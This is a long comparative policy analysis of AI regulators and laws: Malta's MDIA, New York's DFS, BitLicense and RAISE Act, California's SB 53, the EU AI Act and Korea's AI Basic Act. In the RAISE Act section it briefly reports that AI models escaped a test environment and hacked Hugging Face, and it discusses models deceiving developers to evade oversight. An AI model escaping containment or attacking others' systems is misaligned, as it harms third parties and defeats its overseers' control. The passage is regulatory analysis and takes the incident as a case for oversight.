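The certificate's replacement, the Technology Assessment Recognition Framework, covers many technologies and offers several levels of scrutiny. In April 2026 the Malta Digital Innovation Authority (MDIA) issued a "mark of credit" under it to a government ministry for an AI pilot project in utilities. The MDIA's *Mark of Credit* (2026) lasts a year and states that it is not a licence. It covers privacy and security, change management, organisational structure and alignment with the 2019 ethics framework, which therefore outlived the certificate. The project appears to be one of six AI pilots that the MDIA funded, so the assessor would have had a stake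 in its success.

### Regulator and promoter

The Malta Digital Innovation Authority describes itself on its website as "both the regulator and promotor" of innovative technologies. It has had both roles since its foundation, when the long title of the Parliament of Malta's *Malta Digital Innovation Authority Act* (2018) gave it the task of supporting technology innovation as well as "regulatory functions".

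In 2022 the MDIA spent about €428,000 on "information services", mainly branding, advertising, public relations, publications and conferences. This was almost half as much as it spent on staff and 21 times what it earned from its own operations. Its annual report for that year set out a goal of working "with" innovative businesses instead of "against" them by regulating their technology. The MDIA also agreed to work on testing programmes with Open Loop, a policy project that Meta started and supports.

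The overlap extended to its leadership. When Parliament considered Grixti for the chair, he was chief executive of Tech.mt, a partnership between the government and the Chamber of Commerce that helps technology firms expand and attracts foreign investment. He also worked part-time as a technical consultant. Asked about conflicts of interest, he said the Tech.mt job complemented the chair and would strengthen cooperation between the two bodies.

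A small country has practical reasons for combining the roles. Brincat complained of a shortage of AI and blockchain skills, and two bodies would have to compete for the same few specialists. Officials who help firms develop products may also understand those products better when they inspect them. But a body that needs to show that firms like doing business in Malta has a reason to avoid upsetting them.

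No published case shows the MDIA excusing a firm's failings to keep its business. According to Grixti, the MDIA's blockchain requirements were too demanding for the market. The conflict is easier to see in the sandbox, which the MDIA put more effort into next. Developers in this programme build and test a product under guidance before releasing it. In 2022 the MDIA called the sandbox "a soft approach to policy compliance" and introduced technical experts who both guide an applicant and assess its progress. Such help may do more for safety than a certificate nobody wants, but the expert is less independent of the product than an outside auditor.

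The sandbox has remained small. In 2025 it had ten active applications across all technologies, not only AI. Two came from earlier years and were still in progress, and three finished their agreed work and left. Of the five new applicants, two joined, two were awaiting a decision at the end of the year and one withdrew.

In 2026 Malta extended its promotion of AI to the whole population with AI for All, which gives people free access to a premium AI service if they first complete a two-hour course. Brincat told GovInsider, in *Malta gave every citizen AI. Now what?*, that the subscription was a "carrot" to get people to learn how to use AI responsibly. OpenAI supplies the service, but the University of Malta shaped the course, which concentrates on ethics rather than writing prompts. About 6,000 people, roughly 1% of the population, signed up within 48 hours. Before the launch, the MDIA trained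 older people to help others in their parishes through the course.

Almost half of the population already used generative AI, so a course about its risks could be useful even if it attracted few new users. But under the arrangement, Malta's AI regulator also gives out one company's product. This conflict of interest is limited because the European Commission enforces the EU's rules for general-purpose models such as OpenAI's. The government has not decided whether to pay for a second year.

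### What kept the authority going

The MDIA outlasted the certificate, and much of its present work comes from EU law. It was Malta's lead negotiator on the EU's AI Act in 2022. Brincat had already told Camilleri Clarke that he expected EU rules to make certification compulsory and let the MDIA issue fines. In October 2025 the Government of Malta's *Artificial Intelligence Regulations, 2025* (2025) gave it most of the national duties under the Act.

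The MDIA is now the main market surveillance authority for AI, so it investigates systems already on sale or in use and handles complaints about them. It also authorises the bodies that check high-risk systems before release, although Malta's accreditation board assesses those bodies. The MDIA must also run a national AI sandbox that meets the EU's requirements. The data protection commissioner supervises AI in law enforcement.

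It can fine a company up to €350,000 or 1% of its worldwide turnover for each breach, whichever is higher, and another €12,000 for each day the breach continues. The EU Act sets separate penalties. The Maltese regulations cap fines for a public body at €50,000 and €50 a day. The Malta Digital Innovation Authority's *Artificial Intelligence* page gives 2 August 2026 as the start date for these enforcement powers, though the EU has postponed most duties for high-risk systems until at least December 2027.

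The AI Act cannot explain the MDIA's survival before 2025. The government paid almost all its costs while the certificate was failing, and Schembri, who had launched the programme as a junior minister, was the minister responsible for the MDIA in both 2022 and 2025. The MDIA had also found other work, such as running scholarships and AI pilots, and in 2022 the EU gave it €2.6 million to set up a support centre for small businesses. It might have continued as a promotional agency without the AI Act.

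The Act did not guarantee the MDIA a role either. Every EU country has to name authorities to enforce it, but Malta could have chosen others, as it did for law enforcement. The MDIA was an obvious candidate because it already had technical staff and several years' experience of the subject. It grew from 21 employees in 2022 to 44 in 2025, partly because it took over a foundation for digital skills.

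The 2019 certificate was voluntary, but a company must comply with the AI Act if it sells a system that the Act covers. The MDIA's promotional role therefore matters more now. In 2025 the authority helped promote Maltese technology firms at trade fairs in Berlin, London, Dubai and Lisbon. It gained the power to fine such firms under the AI Act only in August 2026, too recently to tell whether it will do so.

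## New York's financial regulator, from crypto to frontier AI

The New York State Department of Financial Services (DFS) has licensed crypto firms since 2015 and now houses the office that will oversee New York's frontier AI law. Malta also put one authority in charge of certifying both technologies, but created it for that purpose, whereas the DFS was already a large regulator of banks and insurers. The DFS told the New York State Assembly that it supervises more than 3,000 financial institutions with nearly $10 trillion in assets. Its job also includes encouraging economic growth, so it has some of the same reasons to please an industry as the Maltese and Bahamian regulators.

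### The BitLicense

Benjamin Lawsky, then head of the DFS, subpoenaed crypto firms in August 2013, before the price boom at the end of that year. He held hearings in January 2014, a month before the Tokyo exchange Mt. Gox failed, and published a draft rule that July. The final version, known as the BitLicense, took effect on 24 June 2015, when Bitcoin had lost about four-fifths of its peak value. Lawsky left the DFS the same month.

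A firm needs a BitLicense if it transmits crypto-assets, holds them for others, or buys and sells them as a business, according to Cole Schotz's *New York Virtual Currency Business License*. The New York Department of Financial Services (DFS) also defined exchange to include swapping one crypto-asset for another, as Malta later did. According to Katten's *New York BitLicense Regulations Virtually Certain to Significantly Impact Transactions*, shops and consumers need no licence if they use crypto only for purchases or investment, and a company with a New York banking charter can offer crypto services without a BitLicense if the DFS approves.

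Applicants pay a $5,000 fee. Like Japan's exchange rules, the BitLicense protects customers' assets directly. A firm must hold as much of each crypto-asset as it owes its customers, and it may not sell or lend what it holds for them. It must also keep a bond or trust account in dollars, appoint a head of cyber-security, submit audited accounts every year and get written approval before it launches a new product. The DFS sets each firm's minimum capital individually and must inspect it at least once every two years.

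The BitLicense shared one weakness with the Maltese and Japanese regimes, which was that firms could keep operating while their applications were pending. The National Law Review praised this policy as forward-thinking and friendly to industry. The exchange Bittrex benefited from it after applying in August 2015. The DFS rejected Bittrex in April 2019, after what Hunton Andrews Kurth described as an extended trial period, partly because the exchange had accepted customers under names such as Donald Duck. The DFS was willing to refuse a large firm, but by then Bittrex had served New Yorkers for more than three years without a licence.

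### Did New York drive the industry away?

Several firms, including Kraken, Bitfinex and ShapeShift, stopped serving New Yorkers in August 2015 rather than apply for a BitLicense. Bitstamp, which did apply, estimated the cost at about $100,000. Critics predicted that the state would lose the industry permanently.

The DFS granted few licences at first. *BitLicense Recipients* (2020), a list kept by the news site CoinDesk, shows one in 2015, one in 2016 and two in 2017, then three between mid-May and mid-June 2018. In 2019 the DFS set up a division for research and innovation, which issued several licences in its first two months. By June 2020 the DFS had approved 25 firms, six of them trust companies with a banking charter.

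In June 2020 the DFS eased the rules further. It issued guidance on how firms could add new coins and proposed a conditional licence for newcomers, according to Steptoe's *New York Publishes New Guidance and Proposed Changes to BitLicense*. PayPal received the first conditional licence that October, working with the licensed firm Paxos. The DFS was still granting licences in 2025, when the exchange Bullish received one.

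The critics were right about the harm to customers and small firms. Ten years later, Kraken still did not serve New Yorkers, who have had fewer exchanges and coins to choose from than other Americans. The forecast of lasting harm to the state itself now looks wrong. Gemini and Paxos grew in New York under DFS supervision, and Circle, the first firm to receive a BitLicense, moved its headquarters from Boston to Manhattan in 2025. But New York's banks and investors would probably have attracted crypto firms under almost any rule, and nobody can count the start-ups that never opened there.

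California's crypto licensing law is another sign that the BitLicense was not a blunder. The law, passed in 2023 with a start date of July 2026, allowed some firms that already held New York's licence to obtain a conditional Californian one.

The licence also kept FTX's American exchange out of New York. It did less to protect customers of Gemini. Gemini let them lend their crypto-assets through Genesis Global Capital, which the DFS did not license. When Genesis stopped withdrawals in November 2022, more than 200,000 Gemini customers lost access to their assets until May 2024. As with FTX in the Bahamas, the regulator supervised one company while another held the assets.

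### Penalties and the bill for supervision

The DFS has imposed its main crypto penalties since 2022, seven years or more after the rule took effect.

| Date | Firm | Settlement | Main failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | Robinhood Crypto | $30 million | Weak money-laundering controls and cyber-security |
| January 2023 | Coinbase | $50 million, plus $50 million to spend on compliance | More than 100,000 unexamined alerts about transactions |
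| February 2024 | Gemini | $37 million | Poor checks on Genesis, among other failings |
| April 2025 | Block | $40 million | Weak money-laundering controls in its Cash App |
| August 2025 | Paxos | $26.5 million, plus $22 million to spend on compliance | Poor checks on its partner Binance |

Genesis Global Trading, a sister company of the failed lender, also paid $8 million in January 2024 and gave up its BitLicense. The penalties show that the DFS enforces the rule, but also that a licensed firm can fall short of it for a long time. Coinbase's backlog built up during the 2021 boom, more than four years after it got its licence.

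The DFS charges its costs to the firms it regulates and takes no money from the state's general budget. Until 2022 it could not bill BitLicense holders for these costs. That April, Eric Adams, the mayor of New York City and a Bitcoin enthusiast, called for the state to scrap the licence. State lawmakers instead extended the charges to crypto firms (New York State Senate, *Assessments to defray operating expenses of the department*, 2022).

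A year later the DFS sharply shortened its list of coins that firms could offer with little paperwork. Jenner & Block's *NYDFS Issues Key New Guidance As It Marks Two Year Milestone* links the change to the previous year's events in the crypto market. The DFS thus relaxed its rules in a quiet market and tightened them after losses, whereas a regulator chasing publicity would have been most generous during the boom. By September 2025 the DFS described its crypto team as one of the largest in the world, according to Insurance Journal's *New York Financial Services Regulator Harris to Depart* (2025). Kaitlin Asrow, who had run that team, became acting head of the department the next month.

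### California's veto and its second attempt

The AI law that the DFS will oversee descends from SB 1047, a California bill by Senator Scott Wiener. The state's legislature passed it in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The bill would have required developers of the largest models, and the companies that supplied their computing power, to take precautions against catastrophic harm. A new Board of Frontier Models would have overseen them. Developers would also have needed the ability to turn off models under their control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

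Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected that the bill selected models by their cost and the computing power used to train them. He argued that smaller models might be just as dangerous, so the bill would give the public a "false sense of security". He also wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems were developing. But he agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe and accepted that it might need to act without Congress.

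The veto could be a case of enthusiasm for an industry blocking a safety rule. Newsom noted that California had 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and he warned against curtailing innovation. But he also recruited experts to advise the state, and their June 2025 report recommended more transparency, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting incidents. Newsom signed a law along these lines, also written by Wiener, exactly one year after the veto.

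California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) cites the experts' report in its findings but keeps the feature that Newsom had criticised most. It covers only models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and most of its duties apply only to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. The main change is that SB 53 drops the Board of Frontier Models and the shutdown requirement, and mostly requires developers to publish and follow their own safety plans. The legislature partly addressed Newsom's complaint by instructing the state's technology department to review the thresholds every year.

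### New York adopts California's text

After the veto of SB 1047, Tatiana Rice of the non-profit Future of Privacy Forum predicted in ABC News' *California governor vetoes bill to create first-in-nation AI safety measures* that other states would copy the bill or do something similar. New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. The original version, which Counsel Stack reproduces, barred developers from releasing a model that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", a ban similar to one in SB 1047. The original fines started at up to $10 million, according to Counsel Stack's *Violations* (2026).

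Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to change it. In her memorandum, she complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026, repealed the first version before it took effect and removed the ban on releasing dangerous models.

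The new text came largely from California. SB 53 opens with the finding that California "is leading the world in artificial intelligence innovation and research". The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) makes the same claim for New York in the same words. Both laws list wildfire forecasting among the benefits of AI, but New York left out the reference to California's expert group. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* says the safety frameworks and transparency reports that the two laws require are identical.

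| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations in training | Same |
| "Large" developers | Over $500 million revenue in the previous year | Same |
| What large developers must publish | A safety framework, and a summary of risk assessments with each new model | Same |
| Confidential reports on risks from a developer's internal use of its models | Every three months, or on a reasonable schedule the developer chooses | Every three months, or on a schedule the state's AI office accepts |
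| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe one occurred |
| Deadline if lives are in immediate danger | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives the reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office within the DFS |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
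| Registration and charges | None | Disclosure statement every two years, and a share of the office's costs |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None in the Act |

The fines are small for these companies. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer that only just qualifies as large, and Coinbase paid $50 million for its unexamined alerts. In both states, smaller developers of frontier models must also report incidents, but the fines apply only to large developers.

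New York also copied a gap in California's definition of a "critical safety incident". An event counts if it kills or injures someone, or if it is a catastrophe (more than 50 casualties or over $1 billion in damage). It also counts if a model deceives its developer to escape oversight in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. An AI system could therefore break into another company's computers without its developer having to report it. This happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California's law, SB 53, did not cover the attack, and Wiener considers that a mistake, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. New York's shorter deadline would not have helped, because it applies to the same list of events.

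### The DFS's AI office

The law puts a new office inside the DFS, under the department's superintendent (New York State Senate, *Definitions*, 2026). The office, called Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), will receive incident reports and register large developers, and it must publish an annual report from 2028. It can also write regulations and consider further reporting requirements (New York State Senate, *Rulemaking authority*, 2026).

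The office has much less power over AI developers than the DFS has over crypto firms. A large developer must file a disclosure statement to operate in New York, but DIGIT does not judge whether its models are safe enough to release. The attorney general must sue to recover the main fines. DIGIT itself can charge $1,000 a day for a missing or false disclosure statement, according to the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026).

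The law requires large developers to cover all the office's direct and indirect costs in proportional shares, an arrangement modelled on the way the DFS pays for its other work. The office therefore does not need a new grant every year to survive, although a future legislature could repeal the charge. This part of the law takes effect only in January 2027, so the DFS had to set up the office before it could bill anyone under the Act.

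Staffing is further behind. DIGIT's first full-time employee, deputy director Marc Gilman, arrived in September 2026, nine months after Hochul signed the Act and just over three months before enforcement was to begin. Gilman had been head of compliance at an AI security company (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November, with a deadline of 1 January. A week later the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the Act and named its leader, but was still hiring its other staff (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

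A small staff matters less here than it did in Estonia, which had far more firms to check. Few companies have both the revenue and the models to count as large frontier developers. But DIGIT will need people who can tell whether a developer's account of its model is credible, and such people are scarce and expensive.

A bill that Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Jordan Wright introduced in late October 2026 would greatly expand the office's job. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) reports that the bill would require developers to submit to independent examiners licensed by the state, and would let DIGIT limit developers' computing power to reduce catastrophic risks. The attorney general could ask a court to halt dangerous activities. These changes would bring AI oversight closer to the BitLicense. If developers choose and pay their own examiners,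 the examiners could face the same conflict of interest as Malta's agents.

### California's first case

New York had no AI law to enforce in 2026, so the only enforcement record is California's. After the Hugging Face attack, Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation, and he subpoenaed OpenAI in late September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that earlier that month the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused the company of a different violation of SB 53, releasing new models without publishing the risk assessments it had promised, including on loss of control.

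In mid-November, California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI. The California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that he called the company a public nuisance, a legal concept much older than any AI law. The lawsuit therefore shows California is willing to act against a leading developer, but is weaker evidence that SB 53 works.

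### Attempts to override state laws

Opponents of state AI laws have sought federal pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state law. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws as part of a budget bill, but in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That December President Donald Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state laws that conflicted with his policy of minimal regulation. An executive order cannot cancel a state law, so the task force must persuade the courts to block those laws.

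Hochul signed the RAISE Act days after Trump's order, as Jones Walker points out. She later called his approach an abdication of responsibility, and the White House replied that a "patchwork" of state laws would harm American innovation. Congress has not since overridden the states, and the main AI bills of late 2026 would leave stronger state laws in place.

Both states prepared for federal rules anyway. Their laws let state officials accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal reporting rule in place of the state's own, and SB 53 expressly does not apply where federal law overrides it.

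### Why the two laws match

New York cannot have learned from SB 53's results, because Gounardes introduced the amendments on 8 January 2026, a week after California's law took effect. New York may have learned from the reasoning in California's expert report, but the DFS's own experience is a clearer influence. The DFS has required financial firms to report cyberattacks within 72 hours since 2017, and already charged the firms it regulated for its costs. However, the 72-hour deadline was also in the first RAISE bill, which would have sent reports to the attorney general and the state's homeland security division rather than the DFS.

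The copied wording is clear evidence of imitation. New York's legislature followed California twice, first passing a bill similar to the one Newsom had vetoed and then one very similar to the law he had signed. But imitation does not explain why New York gave up its stricter version.

Competition for AI firms is the more likely reason, along with the industry's preference for a single standard. The largest developers already had to follow California's SB 53, so a New York law with the same requirements added little cost. Different requirements might have made the state less attractive to AI firms. Hochul presented her version as a common benchmark with California, and OpenAI and Anthropic supported it while asking for a federal law. Other parts of the industry opposed it, and a political fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz campaigned against Alex Bores, the Act's sponsor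 in the Assembly, when he ran for Congress. The published record does not show how much any company influenced the final text.

Coercion is a weaker explanation. Trump's order may have made a moderate law more appealing, but the federal government wanted fewer state laws, and New York passed one anyway.

Firms have less to gain from leaving a state when other states have similar rules. When Kraken left New York in 2015, it could keep operating in most of the country. An AI developer that withdrew its models from New York to avoid the RAISE Act would still face nearly the same duties in California, and Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that Illinois has a law that takes effect in 2027. States may also cooperate on enforcement. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests that they could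 exchange confidential safety reports through a system that financial regulators already use.

The same preference for uniformity could hold standards down, since a state that sets stricter rules alone loses the industry's support. The Hugging Face attack has weakened that constraint. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it in August 2026. If New York passes its second bill first, California will have to decide whether to follow.

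## The EU AI Act and South Korea's AI Basic Act

New York and California aimed their laws at a few developers of the most capable models. The European Union and South Korea passed general AI laws, which cover uses from hiring to water supply as well as powerful models. Lawmakers in both places had started work before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and finished during the boom that followed. The early EU drafts survive, so readers can check what the excitement changed.

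### The EU's draft before ChatGPT

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Ursula von der Leyen, then the incoming Commission president, and Angela Merkel, then German chancellor, had already called in 2019 for an AI equivalent of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022, *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*).

The proposal sorted AI systems by the risk of their intended use. It banned a few practices, such as social scoring by governments. "High-risk" systems, such as those that select job applicants or control medical devices, would have to meet requirements on risk management, record-keeping, accuracy and human oversight before going on sale. Chatbots would have to disclose that they were machines, and most other AI would face no new rules.

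General-purpose models fitted this scheme badly because they have no single intended use. The same model can write a poem or rank job applicants. The Council, where member states' governments negotiate EU laws, took up the problem in late 2021. In August 2022, Siegmann and Anderljung wrote that lawmakers might add specific requirements for such models.

National ambassadors agreed on the Council's position on 18 November 2022, twelve days before ChatGPT came out. Their text would have applied some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that customers could use for high-risk purposes, and left the Commission to work out the details later. This text is the best available evidence of how EU governments would have handled these models without the boom.

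### What the final law added

The European Parliament adopted its position in June 2023, which included separate duties for the developers of large general-purpose models. That November, France, Germany and Italy tried to replace binding rules for these developers with codes of conduct. France and Germany had promising developers of their own, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. Negotiators reached a compromise in December 2023, and the EU published the law on 12 July 2024.

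The law has a chapter on general-purpose models, which the 2021 proposal lacked. It defines them partly as models "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks". Their developers must document how they trained and tested a model, inform the companies that build products on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

Developers have further duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. They must test these models for dangerous weaknesses, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the models against attack. The law presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold that California later chose.

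A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, fills in the details. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) note in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that the risks listed in the code include major accidents, loss of control over AI, and AI assistance with weapons of mass destruction.

EU lawmakers had the idea of regulating general-purpose models before the boom, but the boom probably changed how they did it. The Council's 2022 text depended on what customers might do with a system, whereas the systemic-risk duties depend on what the model itself can do. Lawmakers also set the threshold for those duties at roughly the amount of computation that analysts estimated was used to train GPT-4, the model then in the news. GPT-4, released in March 2023, was also new evidence, even if the threshold may look like a reaction to publicity. It had abilities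 that no model had when the Commission wrote its proposal, and lawmakers would have had to take them into account even without the hype.

Enthusiasm for the industry also created pressure for weaker rules, which the French, German and Italian governments wanted partly to protect their own developers. The boom therefore gave the EU reasons both to write the chapter and to remove its binding duties, but the duties remained.

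There is less sign that the boom hurried the law. Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact* reported in 2022 that lawmakers were already citing the Act's expected influence abroad as a reason to pass it quickly. When the Council approved the Act in 2024, it described the law as the first of its kind in the world and said it could set a global standard. The European Commission's *AI Act* page still says that the law "positions Europe to play a leading role globally". These statements are promotional, but the EU had hoped from the start to write the world's rules, and the law still took more than three years.

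### The digital omnibus

In November 2025 the Commission proposed amending the AI Act, before its largest part had taken effect, as part of the "digital omnibus", a package of changes to several digital laws. The high-risk requirements were due to start on 2 August 2026. Under the proposal, they would instead start once technical standards and guidance were ready, with a final deadline.

Parliament and the Council preferred fixed dates and reached a provisional deal in early May 2026. Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The Council approved it on 29 June. The amendments took effect on 27 July, six days before the high-risk requirements would have started.

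The table shows the timetable now in force, set out in *AI Act*, a guide by the European Parliament's research service, and in the amending law.

| Date | What starts to apply | Original date |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on practices such as social scoring | Same |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models | Same |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including transparency duties, and the Commission's power to fine developers of general-purpose models | Same |
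| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | New |
| 2 December 2026 | Duty to mark AI-generated content, for systems already on sale before August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for each member state to open an AI sandbox | 2 August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | Requirements for high-risk uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 |
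| 2 August 2028 | Requirements for high-risk AI built into regulated products, such as lifts and toys | 2 August 2027 |

The main postponed requirements come from the 2021 draft. The chapter on general-purpose models, which lawmakers rewrote during the boom, started on schedule.

### Readiness or competitiveness

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which made these changes, justifies the delay mainly by a lack of readiness, citing the "delayed availability of standards, common specifications, and alternative guidance" and the late creation of national authorities. Politicians stressed the economy. Marilena Raouna, the Cypriot minister who spoke for the Council on the day of adoption, called it "another decisive step towards a more competitive European Union".

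The lack of readiness is well documented. Harmonised standards turn general requirements, such as accuracy, into technical steps, and the law presumes that firms that follow them comply. The Commission requested standards for high-risk AI in May 2023, before negotiators had agreed on the law. Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management. Governments were late too. Malta, for example, named its main AI authority two months after the deadline.

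The EU AI Act does not require firms to use harmonised standards, so missing standards did not make a delay unavoidable. The Commission has not requested standards for general-purpose models, yet the duties for those models took effect on time, with only the Code of Practice to guide developers. For high-risk systems, the lack of standards mostly meant higher costs and more doubt about what would satisfy an inspector. The readiness argument for a delay was therefore partly economic. In the explanation of its proposal, available on the parliamentary document exchange IPEX, the Commission warned that delays to the standards risked raising compliance costs and "slowing down innovation".

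Other amendments have little to do with missing standards. The EU took machinery out of the Act's direct scope and left the Commission to write equivalent rules under the machinery law. It narrowed the definition of a safety component, so fewer systems count as high-risk. It also replaced a duty to ensure that staff understand AI with a duty to support their learning, and removed the Commission's power to extend a code of practice to firms that had not signed it.

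These changes fit a wider campaign against red tape that followed two 2024 reports on the European economy by former Italian prime ministers Enrico Letta and Mario Draghi. Since February 2025 the Commission had proposed ten packages to simplify laws in areas from farming to defence. The campaign would probably have reached the AI Act without an AI boom, although the boom made Europe's lag behind the United States more visible. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, also reports that pressure from the American government and European companies and politicians led the Commission to consider pausing the Act.

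The omnibus tightened the law in one area by banning sexual deepfakes after a scandal over Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI. The ban clearly targeted a danger in the news, but the harm was well documented and lawmakers drafted the rule with some care. A developer that did not intend its system to make such images breaks the ban only if they are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the system lacks adequate safeguards.

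Some critics wanted much more deregulation. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act overregulates high-risk systems, and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" because the EU mainly gave itself more time. The fixed dates give the standards bodies a deadline, but if the standards are late a third time, the EU must either enforce the rules without them or postpone again.

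### The Brussels effect, forecast and outcome

The Brussels effect is "de facto" when firms apply EU rules to products they sell elsewhere because maintaining two versions costs more, and "de jure" when other governments pass similar laws. The GDPR had both effects, and Siegmann and Anderljung predicted in 2022 that parts of the AI Act would too.

Siegmann and Anderljung based their forecast about companies on five conditions. The EU market was large and multinational firms served much of it, its rules would be strict, and its regulators were competent. Compliance costs were unlikely to drive customers away from AI products, and separate versions of some products would be expensive. They thought the effect especially likely for medical devices and some systems for managing workers, and less likely for credit scoring, where markets are more regional. They expected countries that traded heavily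 with the EU to be the most likely to adopt EU-style laws, and thought the United States unlikely to adopt stricter rules than the EU.

Governments have so far adopted the EU's terms more than its obligations. Schwab and colleagues mapped AI rules on risk assessment, testing, prohibitions and incident reporting in twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer, including the EU, as of 30 July 2026. Sixteen jurisdictions had provisions in at least three of these areas, but only 22% of all provisions were in binding law. Other jurisdictions had adopted versions of the EU's high-risk category, but none had adopted its category of general-purpose models by name. Bills in Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria would place mandatory duties on developers, but none had passed.

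CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* similarly found that few countries were imitating the EU's AI Act. Peru had two AI laws that resembled it, though analysts doubted that Peru could enforce them, and only Canada and Brazil were drafting similar frameworks. Canada's bill lapsed in January 2025. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) is more positive about the Act's reach, comparing its impact on developing countries to the GDPR's. It also cites critics who fear that EU rules will fit badly in countries with different economies and less capacity to enforce them. If a country copies the Act's categories but can't enforce them, its law may do little more than signal good intentions.

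There is less evidence about companies. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) found that Mistral, a French company, was the only language-model provider it studied whose privacy documents explicitly mentioned the AI Act, while terms from the GDPR appeared widely. This is weak evidence that companies ignored the Act, because they wouldn't normally show compliance with an AI law in a privacy policy.

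There is also a dispute over whether AI companies need to apply EU rules abroad. Schwab and colleagues summarise one argument that companies do not need to, because they can sell the same model everywhere and prepare the EU's paperwork only for European customers. The GDPR, by contrast, made firms rebuild the systems that stored their data. The opposing argument is that the Code of Practice sets safety measures for the model itself, so a developer that signs it will usually apply them worldwide.

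The opposing argument is stronger for frontier models, since few companies would train a separate model for Europe. But it is hard to credit the EU for the resulting safety measures, because California now requires the same developers to publish safety plans. Siegmann and Anderljung had suggested that a "California effect" was possible within the United States, and New York's copy of California's law is an example.

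Their most confident prediction about companies concerned high-risk systems, and nobody can test it until the requirements for those systems apply in December 2027. The delay also prevents other governments from learning from the results.

The politics have also changed since 2022. Anton Leicht, an analyst cited by Schwab and colleagues, argues that EU technology rules spread at a time when few politicians abroad paid attention to them. Crum observes that after Donald Trump's re-election, the American government aligned itself closely with the interests of its technology firms and pushed back against EU digital rules. If Leicht is right, the AI boom made the Act better known but also made it harder for the EU to spread its rules abroad.

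### Promotion and regulation in one Korean law

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act almost unanimously on 26 December 2024, less than two weeks after impeaching President Yoon Suk Yeol for declaring martial law. AI was not the country's main concern that month. Korean lawmakers had been introducing AI bills since 2020. A committee merged several in February 2023, but the merged bill lapsed when the Assembly's term ended in May 2024. The new Assembly then merged 19 more, according to *Co-design for Trustworthy AI* (2026). This history suggests that the AI boom revived and reshaped an existing project.

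South Korea's AI Basic Act aims to develop AI and to create a "Foundation for Trust", and its official title lists the aims in that order. It authorises the government to support research, training data, data centres, industrial clusters and specialist education, and to help small firms adopt AI. It sets aside no fixed sum for this, so funding depends on each year's budget.

A company must tell users in advance if a service relies on generative or high-impact AI, and label what generative AI produces. "High-impact" systems are those that could significantly affect life, physical safety or fundamental rights in listed fields, such as health care, energy, drinking water, nuclear facilities and student assessment. Their operators must plan how to manage risks and explain results, protect users, provide human oversight, and keep records showing that they have done so.

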